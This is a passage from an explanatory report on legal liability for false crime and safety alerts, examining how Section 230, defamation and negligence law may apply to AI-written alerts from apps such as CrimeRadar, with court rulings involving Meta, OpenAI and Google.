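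In the United States, liability for a false alert depends largely on who wrote it. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects online services and their users from liability for publishing another person's content, as the Congressional Research Service explains. It does not protect whoever created the content. The law's definition of a creator, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

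The table applies this rule to different kinds of alert.

| Kind of alert | Likely position under Section 230 |
|---|---|
| A resident posts a false warning on Nextdoor | Nextdoor is generally protected, but the resident is not |
| A Citizen employee writes a false alert | Citizen is not protected |
| CrimeRadar's AI misreports a radio call | Unsettled |
| Nextdoor displays a false alert written by Samdesk's AI | Nextdoor has a good case for protection, but Samdesk's position is unsettled |
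| A user reposts a screenshot of a false alert | The user is generally protected, except for anything they add |

CrimeRadar could argue that it only passes on what dispatchers say. *The Pipe Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, makes a broader case for protecting generative AI platforms. It cites a 2019 appeals court decision that protected a website's recommendations and notifications because those features treated all content alike. But those notifications pointed to posts that users had written, while CrimeRadar's software turned a man's name into "shooter," a damaging word the dispatcher had never said. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that Section 230 should not cover new statements generated by AI, and says that no court had explicitly extended it to them when the article was written.

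*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two March 2026 rulings on fraudulent stock ads on Facebook that support this distinction. In one case, the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defense because the company's AI had allegedly helped write the ads. In the other, the plaintiffs focused on how Facebook's algorithms had spread the ads, and the court accepted the defense. The first group of plaintiffs later lost anyway because federal securities law barred their claims. CrimeRadar's position looks weaker than Meta's because its software writes the whole summary instead of improving someone else's text.

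Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects companies in cases about generative AI, but Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes them as increasingly reluctant to apply it early in such cases. A company that can't get a case dismissed early faces the cost of a long lawsuit, which may itself encourage it to check its alerts.

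Without Section 230 protection, a company would be liable only if the injured person proved a claim under ordinary law. In Minnesota, where the Park Rapids man complained about CrimeRadar, a defamation plaintiff must generally show that a false and damaging statement about them reached someone else and that the company was at least negligent, according to Minc Law's *Minneapolis, Minnesota Defamation Lawyers*. The law presumes harm when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime.

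Negligence would probably be the hardest point to argue. A plaintiff could say that the company knew its software misheard radio calls and could cheaply have reviewed alerts about sex crimes. The company could point to its disclaimer. Clear warnings may help defendants in AI cases, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026). In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of the chatbot's warnings about errors. But that journalist had not believed the claim. CrimeRadar sends alerts to many people who didn't ask about the incident, and some share them as news.

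Defamation law would not apply to most false alerts because they identify nobody. A report of a shooter at Town Hall may frighten thousands of people without damaging anyone's reputation. Criminal law is narrower still. Minnesota makes it a misdemeanor to knowingly send false or misleading crime information through the state's alert network (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Criminal Alert Network; False or Misleading Information Prohibited* (2024)). That law doesn't cover a false alert caused by a private app's software error, because the alert isn't sent through the state network and the sender doesn't know it is false.

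The lawsuits Quinn Emanuel describes rely on long-standing law about negligence, defective products and defamation rather than on new rules for AI. New York City's police radio measure, which became law in 2026, affects what scanner apps can receive but doesn't require them to check or correct anything. The measure in the California Assembly analysis calls Section 230 outdated, but Section 230 is a federal law that a state can't change.

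*Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that a German court held Google responsible for defamation after its AI search summaries confused two publishers with firms suspected of fraud. The court ordered Google to remove the statements immediately or pay a fine. A similar order against an alert app would remove a false report, but people who had already read it would learn the truth only if the order also required a correction.
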